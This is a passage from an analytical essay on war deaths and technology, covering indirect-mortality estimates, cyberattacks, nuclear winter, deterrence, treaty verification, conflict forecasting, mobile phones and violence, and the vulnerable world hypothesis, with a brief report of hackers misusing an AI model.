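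The best-known dispute over a baseline concerns the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, by Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, reported the last of five surveys for the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation. The survey covered 14,000 households and found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people per month from January 2006 to April 2007. The paper used the sub-Saharan African average of 1.4 as its baseline. The difference of 0.8, over 16 months and 59.9 million people, gives about 770,000 excess deaths. A baseline of 2.0 would give about 190,000.

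The IRC's five surveys in Congo together put excess deaths since 1998 at 5.4 million. Researchers at the Human Security Report argued that Congo had been much poorer than the African average before the war, and recalculated the last three surveys with a higher baseline death rate. This cut the total for those surveys from over 2.8 million to under 900,000, according to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010). The researchers also objected that the first two surveys did not cover representative areas. Congo Research Group (2010) sided with the IRC, noting that pre-war death rates from the government and UNICEF were only 1.2 to 1.3 per 1,000 people a month.

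Congo's hospitals and economy were already decaying before 1998, so using a pre-war death rate as the baseline attributes to the war some deaths that further decay would have caused anyway. The critics' baseline of 2.0 came from western Congo in 2000, during the war, so it may include some deaths the war caused.

### Indirect deaths per direct death

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 households in Gaza, covering 9,729 people, carried out around New Year 2025. It estimates that 75,200 people had died violently since October 2023 and 16,300 had died of other causes. An estimated 8,540 of the deaths from other causes were indirect deaths, which would not have happened without the war. That is about one indirect death for every nine violent ones. A 2024 letter to The Lancet had projected that indirect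 deaths could be four times the direct ones.

The figure for Gaza is probably too low. Interviewers could not reach the north or Rafah, where little aid arrived, and they missed households with no surviving member aged 16 or over. The survey also ended before famine took hold in Gaza City in August 2025, and Spagat and colleagues expect the ratio has since risen.

Estimates for the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region (2020–22) differ even more. *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia* (McGowan, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of Tigrayans abroad about their relatives to estimate roughly 102,000 excess deaths among people aged 15 and over. Respondents reported 310 wartime deaths, attributing 224 to intentional injury and 64 to starvation or disease. Researchers at Ghent University estimated 518,000 civilian deaths by adding up separate projections for each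 cause, a method McGowan and colleagues consider unsound. A 2022 version of the Ghent estimate implied between 2.5 and 6 indirect deaths for every direct one.

The diaspora survey very likely misses many indirect deaths. It implies that 32 of every 1,000 children died before age five during the war, about the same as an independent estimate for 2019, before the war began. A survey inside Tigray found 59 per 1,000. The region was under blockade, and *Diabetes and natural and man-made disasters* reports that 87 per cent of 106 health facilities assessed in early 2021 were not fully working. Relatives abroad are also less likely to hear about a baby's death than about a brother's.

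Estimates of war deaths can easily miss indirect deaths, as a study of Khartoum State shows. *War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura et al., 2025) compiled three lists of the dead and used the overlap between them to estimate how many people were on none. For example, if two lists of 100 names share ten, each includes about a tenth of the dead, so about 1,000 people died. The study estimated 61,202 deaths in the war's first 14 months, 26,024 of them violent, though the total could be anywhere from 22,000 to 209,000. These figures imply 5.6 non-violent deaths per 1,000 people a year, below Sudan's pre-war rate of 6.5 from all causes. Taken literally, this means the war caused no indirect deaths, which is not credible. The lists contained implausibly few children, and many women and children had left the city.

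| War | Source of the estimate | Indirect deaths per direct death |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, to January 2025 | Household survey | 0.1 |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | Household surveys and ACLED's counts | 0.5 |
| Tigray, 2020–22 | Survey of relatives abroad | 0.3 or less |
| Tigray, 2020–22 | Ghent University's projections | 2.5 to 6 |
| Darfur, 2003–08 | Combined household surveys | More than 4 |
| DR Congo, 2006–07 | Household survey | About 90, or 22 with the critics' baseline |

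The Yemen ratio is uncertain because *Civil war and death in Yemen* estimated an excess death rate so small that its margin of error included zero. The Congo ratio is extreme because violence caused only 0.4 per cent of deaths in the last survey, which covered a period years after the main war had ended, when many people were still dying of disease. Wars also do more indirect harm where people were already poor and sick, and where aid cannot reach them.

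If each direct death in 2025 led to 4 indirect deaths, as in Darfur, Uppsala's count of 244,600 direct deaths would imply about 1.2 million deaths in all. Gaza's early ratio would give about 272,000. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* (Jawad, Hone and colleagues, 2020) compared death rates in 193 countries from 1990 to 2017, with and without conflict. It estimated 29.4 million indirect deaths, or about a million a year, while Uppsala recorded roughly 50,000 deaths a year in conflicts involving states. But poverty and bad government can cause both wars and early deaths, so some of the estimated indirect deaths may not be due to war.

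A low ratio can also be misleading. It falls when aid saves people from hunger, but it also falls when bombs kill more people.

### Could people go back to farming?

Kemp argues that people who have specialised can no longer return to farming or foraging. He told Carrington that if global infrastructure "falls away, we too will fall". Farming data support his argument. Fewer than two in 100 American workers farm, and nearly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mostly from natural gas. Even if everyone knew how to farm, the old methods could not feed eight billion people.

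Ukraine shows that a specialised society can survive severe damage to its infrastructure. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power system since October 2022, and in the spring of 2024 alone the country lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, about half its peak winter demand. Engineers rebuilt substations with donated transformers, and Ukraine imported electricity from the European grid, which it had joined in March 2022. Hospitals and water companies ran on generators. Many cities had no power for much of the day, but trains, banks and hospitals kept working. In January 2026 strikes cut off heating to about half of Kyiv's apartment blocks in freezing weather, and the mayor urged residents to leave temporarily if they could. Nobody has a good count of the people who died of cold or missed treatment, partly because millions have left and the last census was in 2001.

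Ukrainians did not go back to farming. Their specialists kept working, and other countries supplied what Ukraine could not make. A collapsed state would struggle to pay or protect repair crews.

Somalis had no such state after 1991, but most lived in the countryside and could rely on herds and crops. Peter Little's *Somalia: Economy Without State* (2003) describes how herders kept exporting cattle to Kenya. Money-transfer dealers who trusted one another moved cash across borders, and private companies built a cheap telephone network.

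Somalia's famines of 1992 and 2011 hit farming families in the south especially hard. In 1992 militias looted their grain, and in 2011 the jihadist group al-Shabaab kept out many aid agencies during a drought. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that the second famine killed about 258,000 people, more than half of them children under five. Farmers can starve when armed men take the harvest, even while people in cities survive on food brought in by truck. Kemp is right that people with specialised jobs have more to lose, but he underrates how much trade and repair crews protect them.

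### AI and cyberattacks

Hackers can switch off a power network without damaging it. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours by closing switches by hand. In January 2024 malware called FrostyGoop cut the heating to more than 600 apartment blocks in Lviv for about two days. In December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats almost half a million homes, but the heat and power stayed on. Nobody has publicly linked a death to any of these attacks.

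Almost all known deaths from cyberattacks have been in hospitals. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals before and during such attacks. It estimated that from 2016 to 2021 the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. That is about as many people as one drone killed at the Al-Safiya mosque in El Fasher.

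AI could increase these numbers by doing work that used to take skilled teams. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working break-ins. The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear.

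The same ability helps defenders, because those who can show which flaws are dangerous know what to fix first. Anthropic gave the restricted model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Their head start may have been short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap held, anyone could have downloaded a model with cyber abilities similar to the April model's by about November.

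Defenders of power stations and waterworks will probably be the last to benefit from software fixes. A phone maker can send out a fix overnight, but industrial controllers often run for 20 years, and operators may have to shut the plant down to update them. After a state collapses, there may be nobody left to install updates.

A militia can already cut a city's power by using drones to burn out transformers that take months to replace. Cyberattacks are more useful to a state whose enemy is far away. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American energy, water and transport networks for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis. If hackers hit many cities at once, their repair crews could not help one another the way Ukraine's do.

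### Nuclear winter and famine

A nuclear war between great powers could cause more indirect deaths than any other war. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, modelled six nuclear wars. In each, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The researchers used models of crops and fisheries in this colder, darker climate to estimate how many people each country could feed. The table shows three of the six wars, with soot in teragrams (millions of tonnes).

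| War | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures imply 9 to 16 indirect deaths for every direct one, if everyone without food dies. Most of the victims would be in countries that were not bombed.

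Some of the assumptions exaggerate the toll. In the model, countries stop trading food, although some would still have a surplus to sell or give away. The second war in the table uses weapons more than twice as powerful as any that India or Pakistan claimed to have tested. But the model leaves out farmers' loss of fuel, fertiliser and machinery, which makes the toll too low.

Researchers disagree most sharply about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 small nuclear weapons. In the simulation, only about 0.2 of the 3.7 teragrams of soot rose that high, too little for a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel and that the simulation stopped too early.

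Evidence from real fires supports both sides of the nuclear winter debate. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low and did not cause the global cooling that some scientists had feared. But smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere, absorbed sunlight and rose further as it warmed, much as smoke does in nuclear winter models.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published in June 2025 by a National Academies committee that Congress had requested, found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond. It noted that errors accumulate from one step to the next, and recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. At the launch, committee members asked for less attention to extreme cases and more to the whole range of outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA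 and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The five-billion figure is therefore best read as the result of one severe scenario rather than a forecast.

Famine could follow a nuclear war between the United States and Russia even if hardly any soot reached the stratosphere. The two countries supply about a third of the world's wheat exports, and Russia is also one of the largest exporters of fertiliser. Countries that import much of their wheat, such as Egypt, would have to compete with every other importer for the remaining supply.

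## Technologies that prevent or limit war

A nuclear war could kill billions of people, and many scholars believe this prospect has kept the great powers from fighting a large war against one another since Korea. Other technologies may prevent war by less drastic means. Satellites let rivals check each other's arsenals, forecasting software gives early warning of violence, and mobile phones let villagers report armed men to the authorities. Accurate weapons can also save lives by sparing bystanders, and surveillance can do so by stopping unrest early. Most of these tools can also help people who want to fight.

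### The nuclear peace

Before 1945, leaders could hope to win a great-power war quickly and keep their own cities safe. Nuclear weapons removed that hope, because a country that is losing can still destroy the winner's cities. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that this makes even poor strategists cautious. Leaders may wrongly expect an easy victory in a conventional war, but they can all see that new territory is not worth losing several cities. Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer.

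The argument requires each side to have a secure second strike. According to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the United States and the Soviet Union both had one by the mid-1960s. Until then, American war plans leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines, which are very hard to find, did the most to change this. An earlier American method, keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, was expensive and risked accidents. B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Missile submarines are therefore a good example of a military technology that made war less likely.

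The Kargil war of 1999 supports both Waltz and his critics. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers across the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them out but forbade its air force to cross the line. The fighting stayed in one mountainous area, whereas in 1965 and 1971 the two armies had fought along much of their border. But Pakistan may have dared to send the soldiers only because its nuclear weapons made a full-scale Indian reply unlikely. In Ukraine, fear of nuclear war has helped keep NATO troops out, which limits the war but also protects Russia.

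Statistical studies also disagree about whether nuclear weapons make war less likely. In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs to go to war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015 and found no significant difference. There are few pairs of nuclear-armed states, so the result depends heavily on how researchers treat a handful of cases.

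The close calls are the main evidence that deterrence could fail. Besides Petrov's false alarm in 1983, at least three others could have ended badly:

- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to surface. By some crew members' accounts, the captain ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready, and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
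- In November 1979, a training program simulating a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. Fighters took off before officers confirmed that satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

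Somebody caught the mistake each time, but in 1962 that seems to have depended on which officer happened to be aboard. Historians still dispute how close these incidents came to war.

Even if nuclear weapons prevent wars, they could kill more people than they save. Suppose that without them a great-power war would break out every 50 years and kill 50 million people, an average of a million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the weapons save lives on average only if such a war happens less than once every 1,000 years. If it would kill about 5.7 billion, as in the most severe famine scenario, it would have to happen less than once every 5,700 years.

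The historical record is too short to show whether the risk is that low. If nuclear wars happened once every 200 years on average, the world would still have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2026. Statisticians also disagree about whether the long absence of great-power war is unusual enough to need an explanation.

### Verifying treaties and watching ceasefires

Governments that cannot see a rival's weapons tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union could have more than 100 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961. American Corona satellites began sending back photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so better information did not stop the build-up.

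Satellites made it possible to agree on limits. In 1972 the superpowers capped their missile forces, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a treaty on missile defence prohibited it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Later treaties added inspectors, who can count the warheads on a missile inside its silo, which satellites cannot do. American and Russian inspectors made 328 visits under New START before the pandemic stopped them.

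A network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests also has a good record. Its instruments pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. The stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first in 2006, which had a yield below one kiloton and took place before the network was finished.

Sensors are much worse at detecting weapons that need no large buildings or tests. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors, and from above, a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. Verifying a limit on software for autonomous weapons would be even harder, since an army can load the software onto a drone in minutes.

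Sensors can also reassure armies that have just stopped fighting. Under a 1975 agreement between Israel and Egypt, American civilians ran sensors in two mountain passes in the Sinai desert. An army could hardly have moved through the passes unnoticed, so both sides had less reason to fear a surprise attack. Their leaders wanted the ceasefire to hold, and the sensors probably helped them trust it. The two countries made peace in 1979.

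In eastern Ukraine, the two sides had less interest in stopping the fighting. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) used drones and cameras, and counted more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. Fighters shot at or jammed the drones. Each side could read the monitors' daily reports and keep firing, because the reports led to no penalty.

Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) found that peacekeepers cut the risk of a civil war restarting by more than half, even after she allowed for the UN's tendency to go to the hardest places. How much technology adds is less clear. The UN first flew its own surveillance drones in eastern Congo in December 2013. The following May, one of them spotted a capsized boat on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers rescued 14 people. Nobody has convincingly measured whether such drones reduce killing.

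Watching from a distance without troops may even increase violence. In 2007 Amnesty International began publishing satellite images of threatened villages in Darfur, hoping to deter attackers. A draft study by the political scientist Grant Gordon found more violence in the monitored villages than in comparable ones. Amnesty may have chosen villages that were already in greater danger, but the result does not support the idea that attackers stop when they know they are being watched. In 2025, attackers at El Fasher knew they were being watched and did not stop.

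### How forecasting systems work

Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the best-known public system for forecasting conflict, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It predicts how many people will die in fighting that involves a state, both for whole countries and for squares about 55 kilometres across. To compare methods, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) gave 13 teams about 100 variables, such as past deaths and population, for every country and every square in Africa and the Middle East. Using data up to April 2024, the teams had to forecast the deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

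The simplest entries used a country's recent monthly death counts as the range of possible future counts. Others used neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Most teams supplied a set of possible death counts for each month, because an average doesn't show the risk of a disaster. A place with a 60 per cent chance of two deaths and a place with a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths both have an average of 1.2, but only the second needs an emergency plan.

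Forecasting conflict is difficult mainly because peace is so common. In the VIEWS data, 87 per cent of country-months have no conflict deaths, and the figure for the small squares is 99 per cent. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in deaths, most models scored worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models missed outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. These contests also count only deaths in conflicts involving a state, so a forecast that missed a massacre of civilians like the one in El Fasher would not be penalised.

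*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of how forecasting models rely on the recent past. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, the VIEWS forecast resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares, and a rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted this in 8. The actual number of such squares was 7. The paper promotes ShapeFinder, and a single stretch of border is weak evidence of general accuracy.

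ConflictForecast, a second public system, adds newspapers. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, describe how it works:

1. The system collects millions of articles since 1989 from the New York Times, the Economist, the Associated Press, BBC Monitoring and LatinNews.
2. A program sorts the words that tend to appear together into 15 topics, without anyone telling it what to look for, and measures each topic's share of a country's news every month.
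3. A random forest combines the topic shares with past deaths and estimates the risk over the next 3 and 12 months.

One forecast gives the probability of at least one death, and another gives the probability of armed conflict, which the researchers define as 0.5 deaths per million people in a month. For a country of 50 million, that is 25 deaths. A third predicts how intense the violence will be. The system covers more than 170 countries, but it isn't designed to predict invasions of one country by another, so it would not have forecast Russia's attack on Ukraine.

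News is most useful for what the researchers call the hard problem, which is predicting violence in countries with no recent history of it. In countries with recent violence, past deaths already predict more deaths. Mueller and Rauh found that where this signal is missing, certain news topics help, especially ones that become common when conflict is unlikely. The improvement is limited, however. A review on Anticipation Hub (2022), a platform for aid groups that act before disasters, concluded that models predict new conflicts too poorly to be the only trigger for aid.

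### Whether warnings lead to action

A forecast can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 2 of 120 peaceful countries will fall into war next year, and a system flags both and 12 others, so only one alarm in seven is correct. If diplomacy and aid cost $100 million per flagged country and prevent a quarter of the wars, the programme costs $1.4 billion and prevents half a war on average. At $10 billion per war, that saves $5 billion. Mueller and Rauh modelled this trade-off between the costs of conflict and prevention and found that reliable forecasts could save money.

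The calculation assumes that someone pays for the remedy and that it works. Mueller and Rauh also used their forecasts to compare countries facing similar risks. They estimated that power-sharing agreements, in which rivals divide government posts, made violence 8 per cent less frequent and 18 per cent less intense on average. That effect is worthwhile, but much smaller than the quarter assumed above.

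Governments have ignored very specific warnings. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of UN troops in Rwanda, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and orders to register Tutsi for killing. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but his superiors forbade it. In the winter of 2021–22 American officials predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and published intelligence about it. Several European governments doubted the prediction, and Russia invaded anyway, although the warning helped Ukraine's allies send some weapons before the attack.

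The UN acted early in Macedonia, stationing about 1,000 peacekeepers there from 1993 to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading. The country stayed at peace until 2001, two years after the mission left. This does not prove that the troops prevented a war. Also, Macedonia's government had asked for them, whereas the governments or armed groups responsible for most wars do not want anyone to stop the fighting. Hegre and colleagues think that using forecasts to soften a conflict's consequences is more realistic than using them to prevent it.

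### Mobile phones and violence in Africa and Iraq

Rebels can use phones to recruit, plan attacks and warn each other, while villagers can use them to tell the army where the rebels are. Two careful studies reached opposite conclusions about which effect is stronger.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, compared areas of Africa with and without mobile coverage. They divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each 55 kilometres across. In 2007, 37 per cent of the squares had coverage, and in 2008, 3.3 per cent had at least one deadly conflict event. Controlling for population, income, terrain, past conflict and distance from the capital, they estimated that an otherwise average square had about a 1 per cent chance of conflict without coverage and about 1.5 per cent with it. Other versions of the model gave increases of one to three percentage points.

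Phone companies might have built masts in places where conflict was likely for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Pierskalla and Hollenbach predicted coverage from how well each country regulated its phone market, and in a separate test they followed the same map squares over three years. Both tests still linked phone coverage to more violent conflict. Pierskalla and Hollenbach suggest that phones make it easier for rebel leaders to check that members are doing their share and to coordinate scattered units.

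*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) studies attacks in Iraq as the phone network grew from almost nothing during the insurgency. It uses the locations of more than 2,400 towers and about 169,000 attacks recorded by the American-led coalition from 2004 to 2009. Month by month, attacks fell in districts that gained towers. The paper also compares attacks near each tower in the 120 days before and after it began operating. Attacks fell by about 40 per cent of their average level around towers that brought a signal to places that had none. There was no comparable fall around towers that only added capacity where phones already worked.

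The comparison between towers is strong because anything that calmed the whole neighbourhood should have affected both kinds. According to the engineers, land title disputes and slow officials largely determined when a tower opened. The effect was also strong for roadside bombs, even though insurgents could use phones to detonate them. Attacks fell around individual towers, which suggests that tips from residents mattered. If the army had mainly gained from tracking senior commanders' phones, attacks would have fallen across whole districts instead.

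| | Africa | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Squares with and without coverage | Districts over time, and areas before and after a tower opened |
| Violence measured | Whether any deadly event occurred in a year | Number of attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces |
| Records of violence | Mostly press reports | Military reports |
| Result | Chance of conflict up from about 1% to 1.5% or more | About 40% fewer attacks |

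Differences in how violence is recorded could explain part of the disagreement. If reporters hear about violence only where people have phones, places without phones will look peaceful. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) tested this in Afghanistan, where military records contained almost all insurgent attacks. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear in international news. Phones seemed to increase violence in the news data but had no effect in the military records. The paper also found that the effect of phones on violence in Africa shrank for deadlier events, which reporters would probably hear about anyway.

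Hollenbach and Pierskalla repeated their analysis in several ways and found no strong evidence that reporting explained the whole result. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* found that better communications made reports of violence in Africa only slightly more detailed. But it covered only events that had reached the press, so it could not measure how many never did. Some of the increase in Africa is probably due to reporting, but it isn't clear how much.

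The strength of the government is the other likely explanation. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security* (2015), model the chance that the government ends up controlling an area as:

Chance of control = ability to act on information × (tips from residents + information from other sources)

The last two terms add up to at most 1. Suppose other sources supply 0.1 and residents supply either nothing or the remaining 0.9. If the government's ability to act is 0.9, residents' tips raise its chance of control from 9 to 90 per cent. Rebels facing such a government have good reason to limit their violence so that residents don't inform on them. Phones make informing a greater threat because people can call in secret. If the government's ability is only 0.2, the same tips raise its chance of control from 2 to 20 per cent, and the easier coordination that phones allow may matter more to the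 rebels than the risk of informers. Shapiro and Siegel say their model applies to wars against strong governments, such as the American-backed one in Iraq, but not to wars against weak ones, such as Congo's.

*Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict* (Ackermann, Awaworyi Churchill and Smyth, 2021) offers some support for this explanation. In 32 African countries from 2008 to 2018, coverage raised the chance of conflict in a square in the following month by 0.28 percentage points, when the average chance was 0.39 percent. The increase was driven by conflicts between non-state groups, in which residents may have no army to call.

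Armed groups have also disagreed about phones. Iraqi insurgents spared the network and threatened companies that built masts too slowly, while the Taliban ordered towers switched off at night and destroyed some. If the Iraqi result is right, the insurgents were demanding a technology that hurt them. Both findings could be partly true, because phones might make some violence more likely in a quiet area but reduce attacks where a war is already under way.

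### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Better tip-offs help a government find people who have already taken up arms. Bostrom asks what would happen if a single person could destroy a city. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some invention will make devastation extremely likely unless societies change how they are governed. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade.

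Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In a scenario he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered in 1933 that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. In that world, governments couldn't keep the secret for ever or remove all the glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which today means over 8,000 people.

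Another danger is a technology that gives an advantage to whoever attacks first, such as a reliable way to track missile submarines. Normal governments could then start the catastrophe out of fear. Bostrom's other two types are an invention that tempts millions of people to cause small harms that add up to disaster, and one with a danger that nobody foresees.

Bostrom's remedy for "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that individuals could make, is policing that can stop anyone preparing an attack. In his most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes suspicious scenes to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that governments may have to build it in advance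 and keep it on standby, because instructions for a weapon could spread online within days. To prevent first strikes, he proposes a world authority strong enough to disarm every country.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the possibility that it is true as one more reason to strengthen policing and global governance, though he leaves open whether these measures would do more good than harm.

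### Replies to Bostrom

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, doubted that mass destruction is getting easier and warned against relying too much on governance. Armed groups' poor record with biological and chemical weapons partly supports his doubt, but that record dates mostly from before AI could help with laboratory work.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the opposite possibility, a "Friendly World" in which simple recipes for disaster are extremely unlikely to be found, and suggests that the truth could lie anywhere between the two. Nielsen argues that such a recipe could exist even if it has never happened by accident, because materials form at random in nature, while scientists who understand them can search deliberately. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, for example,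 fire might be unknown until chemists learned to start one that would burn across the whole surface.

Abuse is the most serious objection to the Panopticon. Bostrom concedes that it could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a bad world government might never fall. The system would also make many mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have to review about 800,000 false alerts. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities were destroyed, people might support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Harsh policing could also make more people hate the society enough to attack it.

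A system that depends on every government also fails when one of them collapses. The officers might leave their posts, or a faction might seize the monitoring stations, whose data would reveal far more than the scanners the Taliban captured. Keeping the system on standby would not remove this danger, because a new ruler could switch it on.

Surveillance at home does little to stop wars between states. It might make treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom thinks it could just as plausibly make such wars worse if nothing else changed. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

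Bostrom and Nielsen both favour the milder approach of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Bostrom's examples include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and detection of secret weapons programmes. He also suggests background checks for people in risky laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. Such measures threaten liberty far less than universal surveillance. But they would mainly buy time, and Bostrom thinks they would not be enough if attack had a lasting advantage over defence.

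Protective technologies also need funding, and Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety because people who pay nothing still benefit from it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has called for investors and engineers to favour defensive technology, but Nielsen thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to make that profitable.

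It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Jammers protect Ukrainian drivers but also helped the RSF take El Fasher, and missile shields can prompt rivals to build more missiles. Shelters, spare generators and nets over roads are more clearly defensive, because they save lives without giving a neighbour any reason to arm.

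## What war statistics show about technology and deaths

Some technologies make particular attacks deadlier and others save people from them, but data on past wars cannot separate the effect of weapons from everything else that changed. Most studies find no clear trend in the number of soldiers killed per war between the 1820s and the 2000s, even though armies went from muskets to guided missiles. The share of the world's people who die in battle has fallen since about 1950, but researchers disagree about whether that fall is a lasting change or luck.

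### Ways to measure how deadly a war is

The simplest measure is a war's total battle deaths, which political scientists call its severity. On this measure the Second World War is the worst in history. A war's intensity is its battle deaths divided by the prewar population of the countries that fought it. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in a handout on the debate that the Second World War was less intense than the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay.

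Other researchers divide deaths by world population, which gives the risk that a randomly chosen person is killed. The world has about eight times as many people as in the 1820s, so a war that kills 100,000 soldiers today has about an eighth of the death rate it would have had then.

The table uses estimates from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). The last column scales each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion.

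| Conflict | Estimated deaths | Share of world population | Equivalent in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 19% | 1.35 billion |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5% | 390 million |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% | 230 million |

The ancient figures are very uncertain. Because of problems with the Chinese census records, the population-adjusted death toll of the An Lushan rebellion could be anywhere from 240 million, about the same as that of the Second World War, to more than a billion.

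### Pinker's case for decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker measures war mainly by deaths per head of world population. By his figures, war killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people a year during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, fewer than 10 in the 1970s and 1980s, and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. He attributes the decline to stronger states, trade, democracy and the spread of humanitarian ideas. He concludes that people's reasons for fighting affect levels of violence more than their weapons do.

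The rate has risen since he wrote. Uppsala University counted roughly 153,600 battle-related deaths in 2025, or about 1.9 per 100,000 people. That rate is well above the early 2000s level but still far below that of the Korean War.

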